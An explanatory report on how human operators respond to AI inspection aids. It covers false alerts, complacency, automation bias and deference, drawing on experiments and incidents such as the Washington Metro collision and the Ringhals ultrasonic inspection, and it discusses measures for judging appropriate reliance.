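The psychologist Joachim Meyer proposed in 2004 that compliance (acting on an alert) is separate from reliance (trusting that an item without an alert is fine). False alerts should reduce compliance, while misses should reduce reliance. If so, a plant that lowers its alert threshold has to worry about operators dismissing alerts, but not about them spending more time on items without one. If false alerts instead lower trust in the whole system, they may cause both problems.

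*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found evidence for the wider effect. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a gauge for system failures. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that never made a mistake. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alerts. The fourth group's aid gave no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

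The false alerts reduced compliance. Students took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert when the aid also gave false ones, compared with 0.41 seconds when the aid was perfect. They were also slower than students with no aid, who took 0.91 seconds to report the same failures. They still agreed with 93% of the true alerts, so they seem to have checked the gauge before answering.

The researchers measured reliance by students' joystick errors before any alert or failure had occurred. The group with false alerts had an aid that never missed a failure, so they had no reason to watch the gauge while the aid was silent. Yet their tracking error averaged 243, while the groups with no aid and a perfect aid both averaged below 135. The false alerts apparently made students watch the gauge even when the aid was silent. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alerts more easily than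 misses and may conclude that the aid is generally unreliable. The students may also have been reading the gauge in advance to judge the next alert faster.

Manzey and colleagues found no such effect of false alerts on reliance. In their second experiment, students in the group with 90% false alerts checked almost none of the green lights. Students did respond to a small increase in misses: when the share of correct green lights fell from 98% to 93%, they checked about 40% of them. However, the design could have hidden an effect of false alerts. The researchers varied the validity of the lights by changing the number of faulty containers, so the group with the highest share of false alerts also had the most accurate green lights.

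Dixon and colleagues better separated the effects of false alerts and misses, although each of their groups had only eight students. Their result makes it unsafe to assume that false alerts affect only compliance. In inspection, though, some loss of reliance may be useful. In full review with marks, an operator who doesn't trust the AI to mark every defect spends longer on the unmarked data, which slows the work but may reveal defects the AI missed. Flagged-only review lacks this benefit because the operator sees only what the AI flagged.

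### When people keep responding despite false alerts

The best-known evidence against a simple cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where computers raise a conflict alert when two aircraft may come too close. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to examine 497 alerts and found that 47% were false. At facilities with a larger share of false alerts, controllers were no more likely to respond late or fail to respond to true alerts, and aircraft did not lose their required separation more often. Controllers often acted before the alert appeared.

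These were working professionals, an advantage of this study over experiments with students. But they could see the traffic for themselves and notice a conflict without the alert, whereas operators in flagged-only review depend on alerts to notice problems. The alerts were also valid much more often than those on many inspection lines. Other air traffic systems perform far worse. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, report that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in a West African system were false.

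A low response rate does not prove that air traffic controllers have stopped paying attention. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, but many of those alerts were very brief. A controller who has already turned an aircraft, or who sees the alert disappear, may have nothing left to do.

In a driving experiment, people seem to have disregarded unreliable warnings without much harm. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, showed drivers short dashboard-camera videos. When every video contained a hazard, beeps helped drivers locate it faster. In a second experiment with 48 drivers, half of the videos had no hazard and some of the beeps were false. Drivers detected hazards about as well with the beeps as without them, whether 80% or 50% of the beeps were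 true.

The researchers also changed how often a hazard appeared, so false alerts may not explain the whole difference. Still, the drivers could watch the road instead of relying on the beeps. Similarly, an operator who has all the inspection data can search it themselves if there is time.

More false alerts can even make people report more targets. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, studied a task much closer to visual inspection. Seventy participants searched sonar images for underwater mines while an automated aid drew a rectangle around anything suspicious. The aid falsely flagged 12% of the images without a mine at one setting and 24% at a second setting, where it also missed fewer mines. Participants who didn't know about the change reported mines more readily at the second setting. But half of the images contained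 a mine, so about 79% of the alerts at that setting were still true, and the result doesn't show how people would respond if nine alerts in ten were false.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) came closer to the conditions of a manual inspection station. Participants played junior security analysts and decided whether to pass each of 50 alerts to a senior analyst. The alerts were about suspicious logins, such as one account used in Seattle and Moscow within two hours. For 25 participants, half of the alerts were false. For another 26, 43 of the 50 (86%) were false.

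The analysts' median precision, the share of alerts they passed on that were true, was 80% in the group with fewer false alerts and 33% in the group with more. The study's abstract gives this drop as 47%, but it is 47 percentage points. The group with more false alerts also took about 40% longer, with a median of 18.8 minutes instead of 13.4. The share of true alerts that analysts found did not differ significantly, with medians of 83% in the group with fewer false alerts and 86% in the group with more.

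The different mix of alerts, rather than worse judgement, could explain most of the fall in precision. Suppose an analyst forwards 80% of true alerts and 20% of false ones. With 25 of each, the analyst's precision is 80%. With seven true alerts and 43 false ones, it falls to 39%, although the analyst's judgement has not changed. The average share of correct decisions was almost the same in the two groups, at 75% and 76%. The extra time may also be partly due to the mix, if false alerts take longer to judge.

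The detection result is uncertain too. With only seven true alerts, missing one changed a participant's detection rate by 14 percentage points. Average detection was 78% in the group with fewer false alerts and 69% in the group with more, so a larger study might have found a real decline. The experiment does show that people can keep examining alerts when most are false, at least when they work for less than an hour and have no other tasks.

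### Rare defects in a queue of alerts

An operator who examines every alert can still miss real defects. People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. When operators review only flagged parts, the prevalence they face is the alert validity, the share of alerts that are true. In the 10,000-part example with the loose threshold, that is 9%, compared with 0.5% among all parts.

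Signal detection theory offers one explanation for the effect. Operators have their own threshold for calling a part defective and, as with the AI's threshold, the best setting rises as defects become rarer. Suppose an operator has a d′ of 2 and treats a miss and a wrongly rejected part as equally bad. At the best threshold, this operator would confirm 84% of the true alerts if half of all alerts were true, but only 44% if 9% were true and 10% if 1% were true.

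If a miss counts ten times as much as a wrongly rejected part, the same operator would still confirm 84% of the true alerts when only 9% of alerts are valid. Some participants in the login experiment may also have given misses extra weight. One participant in the group with more false alerts forwarded many doubtful ones "so that a threat would not go unnoticed".

Seeing few true alerts may also leave people less able to tell them from false ones. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* describes a 2012 study by Dutt and colleagues, who trained people on sets of security alerts in which either 52% or 12% were true. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were true. Those who trained with fewer true alerts found fewer threats and raised more false alarms. If they had only become more reluctant to call an alert true, they would have raised fewer false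 alarms as well. They may have seen too few real threats to learn what one looks like.

Sawyer and Hancock (2018) found that people became worse at spotting malicious emails as these became rarer, although the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless. That is close to the share of false calls on the Siemens line. Inspecting solder joints is a different task, so the size of the effect may differ. But if the Siemens operators missed one in five of the real defects shown to them, they would dismiss about nine a day as false, in addition to the 35 they confirmed on average.

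### The Washington Metro collision

On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) describes the fault and the control centre's alerts.

The Metro uses electrical circuits in the track to detect trains. One of these circuits had missed almost every train that crossed it in the five days before the collision. When a train stopped with its full length inside that circuit's stretch of track, the control system treated the track as empty and commanded the train behind it to run at 55 mph.

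The control centre's software had raised alerts about track circuits near Fort Totten during those five days. But across the network it was raising about 8,000 track-circuit alerts a week, or one every 75 seconds. About 100 of the 3,000 circuits produced most of them. The Metro had classed these alerts as minor, so if controllers did not respond to one within 60 seconds, the software acknowledged and deleted it. Circuit symbols on the screen could also return to normal without a controller doing anything.

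The NTSB investigators concluded that so many alerts would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers to faults in the circuits. They gave the probable cause of the collision as the failed circuit equipment and Metro's failure to use a test across the whole system that would have found the fault, and did not blame controllers for ignoring an alert. It was unclear what controllers were supposed to do about these alerts, and their screens were not designed to warn of an imminent collision. Engineers had a better chance to prevent the collision in the preceding days, when they could have investigated the repeated alerts.

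Many of the alerts may not have been strictly false, because circuits across the network were malfunctioning. The alerts had become less effective partly because they required no response. An inspection model can create the same problem if it correctly detects harmless marks that the operator never has to act on. After the collision, the Metro began developing a detection method with fewer false alerts. The NTSB supported this work and expected it to help controllers if engineers also paid more attention to the faults the system reported.

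## When operators stop checking the AI

Operators may also stop checking an AI because it is usually right. They seldom find an error, so they look less closely and can miss the few it makes. Psychologists call it complacency when someone monitors an automated system too little to notice a failure, like a pilot who trusts the autopilot and stops watching the instruments. They call it automation bias when someone uses an automated aid's output as a shortcut instead of examining the evidence. Bertović (2016), in *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, explains that researchers long studied the two separately, although both involve too little attention to the information that would reveal an error.

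### How checking fades

Checking a correct output takes time and changes nothing. At the loose threshold in the 10,000-part example, the AI raises no alert on about 9,450 parts, of which two or three are defective. An operator who rechecked all of these parts would find about one missed defect per 3,800 parts. At eight seconds a part, that is more than eight hours of work for each defect found.

Operators can stop checking without ever deciding to. Skipping a few checks usually has no consequence, so they skip a few more. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) calls this "learned carelessness" and applies the idea to AI tools that help experts review nuclear safety documents. Stein argues that an aid that is 95% accurate may do the most damage after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary. Stein acknowledges that there is little direct evidence from nuclear review,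 where such tools are new, and relies mainly on studies from medicine and aviation.

Operators turn the attention they save to other work. In the research Bertović reviews, complacency appears when the automation is reliable and people have several tasks and too little time. Greater reliability may make complacency worse, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Oakley and colleagues, people detected fewer of the automation's failures as its reliability rose from 35% to 95%. Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), however, found that people relied too much on an aid whether it was 60%, 75% or 90% reliable.

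Operators also come to treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a part is sound. They are partly right, because in the 10,000-part example the absence of an alert lowers the chance of a defect from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 3,800. But this holds only for the kinds of defect the AI can detect. If a new supplier's parts have a fault that the model scores like sound metal, the absence of an alert is not evidence that the fault is absent, yet the operator sees the same unmarked image.

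Over months, operators may lose some of the skill they need to check the AI's results properly. *Human Factors in Non Destructive Testing* (Bertovic, 2025) lists skill loss among the main challenges of bringing AI into inspection. Stein adds that a second reviewer may not help, because each person can assume the other has checked. In one experiment Stein cites, teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems the automation had failed to flag.

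### Errors of omission and commission

An operator commits an error of omission by overlooking a defect because the AI did not flag it. An error of commission is accepting a wrong output, for example by scrapping a sound part because the AI flagged it or recording a crack length that the AI measured incorrectly. Relying too much on the absence of alerts leads to errors of omission, while complying too much with alerts leads to errors of commission.

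Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested people who were not pilots in a flight simulator. According to Bertović, participants had a detection rate of 97% when they worked alone but 59% with an automated aid. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, 65% of them followed it at least once, even though other information contradicted it.

A study of breast X-rays by Alberdi and colleagues (2004) is closer to industrial inspection. Experienced readers examined 60 cases, half of them with cancer, either unaided or with software that marked suspicious areas. The software marked ten of the cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for eleven and missed nine. Readers with the software found fewer of the unmarked and wrongly marked cancers than readers without it.

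Some people make errors of commission because they don't check the evidence fully, while others see that it contradicts the aid and decide that the aid must be right. Manzey and colleagues (2012) also found signs that people can look straight at contradictory information without taking it in. A record that an operator opened an image therefore doesn't prove that they checked it.

### Seventy trainees and seven planted errors

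Bertović studied deference in non-destructive testing, which inspects a part without damaging it. Seventy trainees checked images from an eddy-current inspection, which finds flaws by their effect on electric currents in the metal. The images showed 36 real defects in welds on containers for spent nuclear fuel. Each trainee also received reports, supposedly produced by an automated aid, that listed and measured the defects.

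Bertović had prepared the reports and planted seven errors in them: three missed defects, two wrong sizes and two false alerts. Half of the trainees read that the aid was "almost always correct" and half that it was "not always correct". The difference in wording had no measurable effect on how they rated the aid after using it.

| Planted error | Number | Average number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Missed defect | 3 | 1.75 |
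| Wrong size | 2 | 0.97 |
| False alert | 2 | 1.07 |

The 68 trainees in the analysis accepted an average of 3.8 of the seven errors, or 54%, and all of them accepted at least one. When the aid was right, 15% still made at least one wrong detection decision, and 71% changed at least one correct size. Bertović suspects that many of the size changes came from misunderstanding the measuring rules.

Overall, the trainees found 94% of the defects, compared with 91% for the aid alone, but 86% of their sizes were correct, compared with 94% of the aid's. Only eight trainees found every defect.

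Screen recordings show that all 44 trainees opened every image, as the instructions required, but only 57% zoomed in on all 36 defects and only 39% measured them all. Those who accepted two or three of the missed defects had zoomed in much less often than those who accepted one or none.

This pattern is consistent with deference, but Bertović did not test a group that inspected the images without the aid's reports. Some trainees would probably have overlooked the same defects unaided, and a trainee in a hurry would zoom less and miss more. The experiment shows that a human check can miss half of an aid's errors, but not how many of those errors the trainees would have avoided by working alone.

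Finding one error seems to make people check more carefully. Trainees who caught the aid's first error among the first seven defects accepted an average of 2.9 errors, compared with 4.1 for those who caught one later. Careful trainees were more likely to catch an error early, so carefulness explains some of the difference. But Bertović had put the images in random order, and trainees who met an error sooner also tended to catch one sooner, so chance also affected who caught one early.

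Other research that Bertović reviews found that people tend to fall back on their own judgement after seeing an aid fail, and that a bad experience lowers trust more than a good one raises it. Knowing that an aid can fail has much less effect than seeing it fail. The change may not last, though. In the emergency-vehicle experiment described earlier, the effect of a false first warning had almost disappeared after one true warning.

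In Bertović's test, the first planted error always came within the first ten defects, and the aid was wrong on 18% of the task. An operator with a good industrial system might see thousands of correct outputs before the first error, so trainees who had worked with such a system might have accepted even more errors.

### When an alarm points to the wrong place

A false alert can lead an operator to miss a real defect elsewhere in the same image, even if the operator correctly dismisses the alert. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) studied this with professional airport screeners. The analysis included 99 of the screeners tested, who numbered 112 according to the paper's main text and 115 according to its highlights.

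The screeners had 15 seconds to check each X-ray image of a bag for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated detection system helped them only with bombs, by drawing a red frame around anything that might be explosive. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and gave 32 false alarms. In one group, all the false alarms were on harmless bags. In another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the image, and the third group had 16 of each kind.

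Both groups with misplaced alarms found fewer of the knives, by about 8 percentage points, than the group whose wrong alarms were all on harmless bags. In the group with the most misplaced alarms, only half of the knives shared an image with one. If that group found the other half as often as usual, a misplaced alarm lowered the chance of finding a knife in the same image by about 16 percentage points. Misplaced alarms had no clear effect on how often people found guns, which are easier to see.

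Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners stopped searching once they had dealt with the alarm. Radiologists call a similar effect "satisfaction of search", in which someone who finds one abnormality stops looking for others. Huegli and colleagues don't think the screeners were complacent, because the screeners accepted true alarms far more often than wrong ones and took about as long to find guns and knives in every group.

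The same thing could happen on a circuit-board line. An operator might examine a flagged smear, find it harmless and pass the board without noticing that a component is missing. The operator's decision about the alert would still count as correct in the confirmation rate. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm for a second search, while screeners keep looking for other threats. They expect misplaced alarms to do more harm at real checkpoints, where far fewer than 24% of bags contain a threat.

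### Palisades: a crack that earlier reports explained away

Inspectors can defer to an old report as they can to an AI. In one case that didn't involve AI, a November 2018 inspection at the Palisades nuclear plant in Michigan revealed a leak in the reactor's steel lid, caused by a crack in one of the tubes that pass through it. Sanquist and Harrison (2021) explain in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* that the crack had grown over 12 years and was visible in the recorded ultrasonic data.

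Earlier inspectors had attributed the signal to the shape of the metal, and later ones relied on that explanation. They compared each new recording only with the previous one, which hid how much the signal had grown over the years. Their training had focused on cracks that start on the outside of a tube, and they believed that cracks like this one, which start on the inside, could not occur. Nobody reviewed their work independently.

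Many inspectors may rely on an earlier reader's conclusion, which Sanquist and Harrison call "satisfaction of report", a term from radiology. In a 1986 survey that Bertović cites, 66% of inspectors said they were unlikely to find something that another inspector had missed. An AI's verdict could have the same influence if it goes into the plant's records and the next inspector treats it as settled.

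The Palisades case also shows why a plant might want an AI to read the data. A model that analyzed each recording without the old reports would not have been influenced by the inspectors' explanation. It could still have repeated their mistake if its developers had used the inspectors' verdicts as training labels.

### Ringhals: from full review to reliance

The AI at Sweden's Ringhals plant, which Trueflaw developed with EPRI, screens the same kind of tube as the one that cracked at Palisades. According to Virkkunen (2025), Trueflaw's chief executive, the company built the model in 2020, and a year later it found every flaw in a set of qualification data. Field trials in the US followed in 2022 and 2023. According to EPRI Journal, the trials were separate from the plants' formal inspections, and the model flagged about 3% of the data on average, even though its developers had set it to favour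 detection over a low flag rate.

Vattenfall, which runs Ringhals, wanted the AI to screen all the data before the analysts saw any. This would save the most time while the reactor was shut down, but EPRI's Leif Esp considered it "kind of an aggressive first step". The AI would no longer be a backup for a full human inspection.

Sweden requires a new inspection method to pass two stages of qualification. In the open stage, inspectors try the method on metal samples they can study beforehand. In the blind stage, they must find flaws in similar samples without knowing where the flaws are. Ringhals had no samples of its own, so EPRI shipped some from the US, and the Swedish qualification body approved them.

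In the blind test, the AI had to flag every known flaw before the analysts could look at any of the data, and it did. The analysts then received the flagged areas but could also consult the rest of the data. Everyone who took the test with the AI passed. The developers had frozen the model, so it always gives the same output for the same data, and the plant keeps using the version that passed.

The first qualified inspection took place around the start of June 2025, with the inspection company Wesdyne, according to Trueflaw's *Nuclear Industry First AI Powered Ultrasonic Inspection in Ringhals, Sweden* (2025). The analysts went from rechecking all the data to trusting the model within days, and the plant used it fully from the start of the second outage. Esp says the AI shortened the inspection overall.

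The analysts had a strong practical reason to stop rechecking the AI's results, because a full recheck cancels most of the time saved. EPRI says the AI cut the review from four days to about four hours in one US field trial. Neither the quick inspection nor the analysts' confidence shows whether they were justified in stopping the rechecks.

### What would show that less checking is justified

Analysts may recheck the AI's work for several days and find few missed cracks simply because there were few cracks. If a reactor lid has none, the recheck will find no misses, whether the model can detect every crack or none at all. The recheck can still show whether the AI flags other signals that the analysts consider important.

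The blind test is better evidence, because the samples did contain flaws. Its strength depends on how many there were, which EPRI Journal does not report. Deng's reasoning about false-alert rates works for misses too. If a model finds all of n independent flaws, the highest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This comes to 26% for 10 flaws, 10% for 29 flaws and 5% for 59. The calculation also assumes that the flaws in the test resemble those in the plant. A perfect score on American samples is weaker evidence of performance at Ringhals if the tubes there crack differently or produce noisier data.

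To find out whether it can safely reduce checking, a plant could have analysts review a random sample of the unflagged data without seeing the AI's results. It could also insert known flaws into the data and compare the share that the AI and analysts find together under light checking with the share found under full human review. If the shares are equal, relying on the AI doesn't cause analysts to miss more flaws, whatever their reasons for relying on it.

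Operators' trust in the AI is a poor substitute for these measurements, because trust can change without behaviour changing, and vice versa. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025) kept 36 naval operators awake for about 24 hours. The operators searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats while a system circled possible targets.

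| | Rested | After midnight | Next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cues accepted | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Correct cues rejected | 22% | 17% | 19% |
| Trust in the system, from 1 to 7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The operators' trust had fallen by the next morning, but they did not clearly change how they used the cues. They also became more confident in their own false alarms, which is a concern if a plant uses an inspector's confidence to decide which findings need a second look. The evidence was too weak to show whether they wrongly accepted cues any more or less often.

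The experiment doesn't show whether the cues protected the operators from the effects of fatigue, because the operators worked without cues only when rested. Smith and colleagues think the operators' experience with the task probably explains why they kept finding targets when tired. The fall in trust may also have come from repeated use of an imperfect system.

Trust ratings were just as uninformative in the airport experiment. Screeners in all three groups reported similar trust, although those with misplaced alarms missed more knives. In Bertović's experiment, trainees who rated the aid more highly than themselves accepted no more of its errors than the others did. A plant that surveys its analysts' trust in the AI will learn little about how often they check it.

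### When deferring is the better choice

Operators are often right to follow an AI that is more accurate than they are. Suppose that, on a set of doubtful joints, the AI gives the correct verdict 95% of the time and the operator 85%, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on 18.5% of the joints, and the AI will be right in 77% of those disagreements.

Human inspectors make mistakes too. Sanquist and Harrison cite an estimate that errors occur in 3.5% to 4% of all medical imaging studies. They also describe a crack signal about a quarter of an inch long that analysts missed at the Shearon Harris nuclear plant in 2012, possibly in part because of long hours, noise and cramped conditions. An AI doesn't get tired, so relying on it for the repetitive search could reduce such misses.

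Some inspection procedures already build in this reliance. Virkkunen describes an ultrasonic inspection of hollow axles, in use since 2019, in which the inspector looks only at the places the AI marks. This is flagged-only review, so the organisation has to show that the model's detection rate is high enough.

The risk of deferring to an AI depends on both how often it is wrong and how much harm its errors could do. Stein cites a randomised study in which an accurate AI raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. On those figures, AI would improve accuracy on average if its output were biased in less than about 20% to 28% of cases. Even then, it could cause serious harm if its errors were concentrated on one dangerous defect.

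An operator therefore needs to know which defects the AI detects well. Relying completely on the airport system would have been a mistake even for bombs, the one threat it was meant to detect. It marked 75% of them, but the screeners in each group found 90% to 93%, so they must have caught at least 60% of the bombs it missed. The system gave no help with knives, so the lack of a mark was no reason to stop looking for them.

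## Measuring response and deference

Two operators can follow the AI equally often, one when it is right and the other when it is wrong, and their inspection records may look the same. The simplest measures need only the alerts, the operator's decisions and their times. Better measures also need either the true state of each item (see the next section for how to establish it) or the operator's judgement before seeing the AI's output.

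| Measure | Formula | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Response rate | Alerts examined or acted on in time ÷ all alerts | The time of each alert and of the operator's first action, and a time limit |
| Response time | Time of the operator's decision − time of the alert | The time of each alert and decision |
| Confirmation rate | Alerts judged to be real defects ÷ all alerts | The operator's verdict on each alert |
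| Agreement rate | Items on which the final decision matches the AI's output ÷ all items | The AI's output and the final decision for each item |
| Agreement when the AI is right | Correct outputs followed ÷ all correct outputs | The same, plus the true state of each item |
| Agreement when the AI is wrong | Wrong outputs followed ÷ all wrong outputs | The same, plus the true state of each item |

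### Response rate and response time

A high response rate doesn't prove that anyone examined the alerts. Bertović's trainees, for example, opened every image, but many did not zoom in on every defect. Software can also record a response that nobody made. On the Washington Metro, where the system acknowledged alerts automatically, counting acknowledgements would have given a response rate of 100%.

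The response rate also doesn't show which alerts the operator skipped. If 9 of 100 alerts are true and the operator answers 91, the 9 skipped alerts could all be false or all be true.

Only answered alerts have response times. If an operator answers 40 of 100 alerts in five seconds each and ignores the rest, the median recorded time is five seconds, although most alerts got no answer. A plant can avoid this by counting every unanswered alert as slower than the time limit. Recording when the operator opened the item also helps, because a board may wait an hour at a manual station before anyone looks at it.

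Short inspection times are hard to interpret because a fast inspector may be skilled or may not be looking. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a work test in which candidates may use an AI assistant. The test records each candidate's time but gives no marks for speed, because someone who sends the AI's answer without reading it will always finish first.

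### Confirmation rate

The confirmation rate mixes the quality of the alerts with the judgement of the operator:

confirmation rate = V × h + (1 − V) × f

Here V is alert validity, h is the share of true alerts that the operator confirms, and f is the share of false alerts that the operator wrongly confirms. At the loose threshold in the 10,000-part example, V is about 9%. An operator who confirms 90% of true alerts and 10% of false ones has a confirmation rate of 17%. An operator who confirms 50% of true alerts and 14% of false ones also has a confirmation rate of 17%, but dismisses about 24 real defects instead of 5.

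The confirmation rate is the share of alerts that operators confirm as defects. It can fall because the AI is raising more false alerts, defects have become rarer, or operators are dismissing more true alerts, and the operators' verdicts alone aren't enough to tell which. The validity of about 1% on the Siemens circuit-board line is, strictly speaking, a confirmation rate.

If operators leave some alerts unanswered, the plant should calculate the confirmation rate as a share of the alerts they examined, not of all alerts. Otherwise the confirmation rate falls whenever the response rate does.

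### Two operators who agree with the AI equally often

Suppose an AI gives the right output on 950 of 1,000 items, and two operators make the final pass-or-reject decisions.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed | 930 of 950 | 880 of 950 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Agreement rate | 93% | 93% |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 98% | 88% |

When an AI is 95% accurate and an operator agrees with it 93% of the time, the final accuracy can lie anywhere from 88% to 98%. Over 1,000 inspections, such an operator overrules the AI 70 times. If operator A is right in 50 of those cases, the final accuracy is 3 percentage points higher than the AI's alone. If operator B is right in none, it is 7 points lower.

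Researchers still widely use the agreement rate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice. Eight reported the agreement rate, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither measure shows whether following the AI was the right choice.

The agreement rate can also mislead in flagged-only review, because operators don't judge the unflagged parts. If the plant counts those parts as agreement, an operator who dismisses 83% of the alerts in the 10,000-part example still "agrees" with the AI on more than 95% of parts. If the plant counts only flagged parts, and an alert means "this part is defective", the agreement rate is the same as the confirmation rate.

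Measuring agreement separately for correct and wrong AI outputs shows how the two operators differ. Operator A follows 98% of the correct outputs and none of the wrong ones, while Operator B follows 93% of the correct outputs and all of the wrong ones. Researchers usually call following a wrong output over-reliance and rejecting a correct one under-reliance.

An experiment on AI explanations shows why it matters to measure responses to correct and wrong advice separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants were more likely to follow correct advice or overrule wrong advice when the AI explained itself, by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points depending on the format of the explanation. But they overruled wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The overall improvement came from following correct advice more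 often, so plant managers who hoped explanations would help operators catch the AI's errors would have misread the combined score.

In inspection, the wrong outputs need to be split further into false alerts and misses. At the loose threshold, the AI in the 10,000-part example makes about 500 errors, of which only two or three are misses. An operator who reviews every part, rejects all the false alerts and accepts all the misses would follow 0.5% of the wrong outputs. That rate looks excellent, but the operator adds nothing to the AI's detection rate.

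Small samples also make estimates of deference imprecise. If an operator follows 25 of 50 wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for their long-run rate is about 36% to 64%.

### Recording a judgement before the AI's output

An operator who accepts a wrong output may have deferred to the AI or may have made the same mistake independently. Suppose operators C and D each accept 20 of the AI's 50 wrong outputs. C judged all 50 items correctly before seeing the output, then deferred to the AI on 20 of them. D judged 30 correctly beforehand and kept those judgements, but had already misjudged the other 20. The AI did not cause D's errors, so D needs clearer images or more practice at recognising defects.

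In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues proposed two measures that separate these cases. The operator judges the item, sees the AI's output and then makes a final decision.

relative AI reliance = times the operator switched to the AI's right answer ÷ times the operator was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the operator kept a right answer ÷ times the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong

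D's relative self-reliance is 30/30, or 100%, while C's is 30/50, or 60%. Both denominators depend on the operator's first judgement, so the plant has to record it before the operator sees the AI's output. Asking afterwards doesn't work well because the operator already knows what the AI concluded.

An operator who always switches to the AI's answer scores 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance, and one who never switches scores the reverse. A change in the display can move the two scores in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples increased relative AI reliance compared with explanations based on features of the case, but reduced relative self-reliance compared with no explanation. The ranges were wide (0.3% to 32.9% for the increase and 1.0% to 24.6% for the reduction),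 so the direction of each effect is more certain than its size.

Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases in which the AI agrees with the operator's first judgement, since it is unclear whether the operator relied on the AI or on their own judgement. This also leaves out some benefits and harms of working together. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, recorded trivia teams' answers before and after the teams saw suggestions from two AI systems. The teams failed to adopt a correct suggestion in 3.9% of opportunities and were misled by a wrong one in 1.7%. But when one system agreed with a team's wrong first answer, teams failed to adopt the other system's correct answer 64.5% of the time. Teams also found the right answer in 5.5% of cases in which neither they nor the AI had it at first.

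A plant may need many items to get dependable figures. If the operator is right 85% of the time, the AI is right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, 1,000 items provide about 142 chances to measure relative AI reliance but only about 42 to measure relative self-reliance. Most of those 42 would be false alerts unless the plant planted defects that the AI misses.

Having inspectors judge an item before they see the AI's result also takes time. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) had eight professionals mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. The professionals took longer when the AI checked their work afterwards than when it helped from the start, and most preferred help from the start. A plant could limit the extra time by asking for a first judgement on only a random sample of items.

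### How much accuracy survives wrong advice

Recording people's judgements before they see advice also lets researchers measure how much harm wrong advice does. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalyses data from five earlier studies with 1,074 participants. It uses what Liu calls a stress test, which compares people's accuracy before and after they see advice known to be wrong.

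Two of the studies asked each participant for 24 judgements and gave misleading advice on five of them. One involved 244 non-experts judging art, and the other involved 223 dermatology participants with an average of 15.5 years' experience.

| | Art | Dermatology |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before misleading advice | 0.512 | 0.510 |
| Accuracy after misleading advice | 0.340 | 0.439 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.306 | 0.100 |
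| Relative self-reliance | 0.666 | 0.851 |

Accuracy fell by 17 percentage points in art and 7 in dermatology. Relative self-reliance accounts for almost all of this. The art participants kept about two-thirds of their correct answers, which alone would lower accuracy from 51.2% to 34.1%. The dermatology participants resisted bad advice better but also ignored more good advice, adopting only a tenth of the correct answers that could have fixed their mistakes. Both the tasks and the people differed, so the comparison doesn't show that experience caused the difference.

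Individuals faced the same trade-off. Art participants who stayed more accurate under misleading advice tended to do worse on the 19 judgements where the AI was right (a correlation of −0.42). A plant that tests operators only on the AI's errors would therefore favour people who ignore it. Each participant saw only five misleading cases, so one answer changes a person's score by 20 percentage points. This makes the test better suited to comparing groups than to ranking individuals.

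Liu's reanalysis of a trip-planning experiment shows that final accuracy can be misleading without a first judgement to compare it with. Under misleading advice, average accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across the experiment's six conditions. Most of that difference existed before people saw the advice, so the range doesn't show that people in some conditions were far more gullible. Across all conditions, the advice lowered accuracy by only 1.6 percentage points, from 47.3% to 45.7%.

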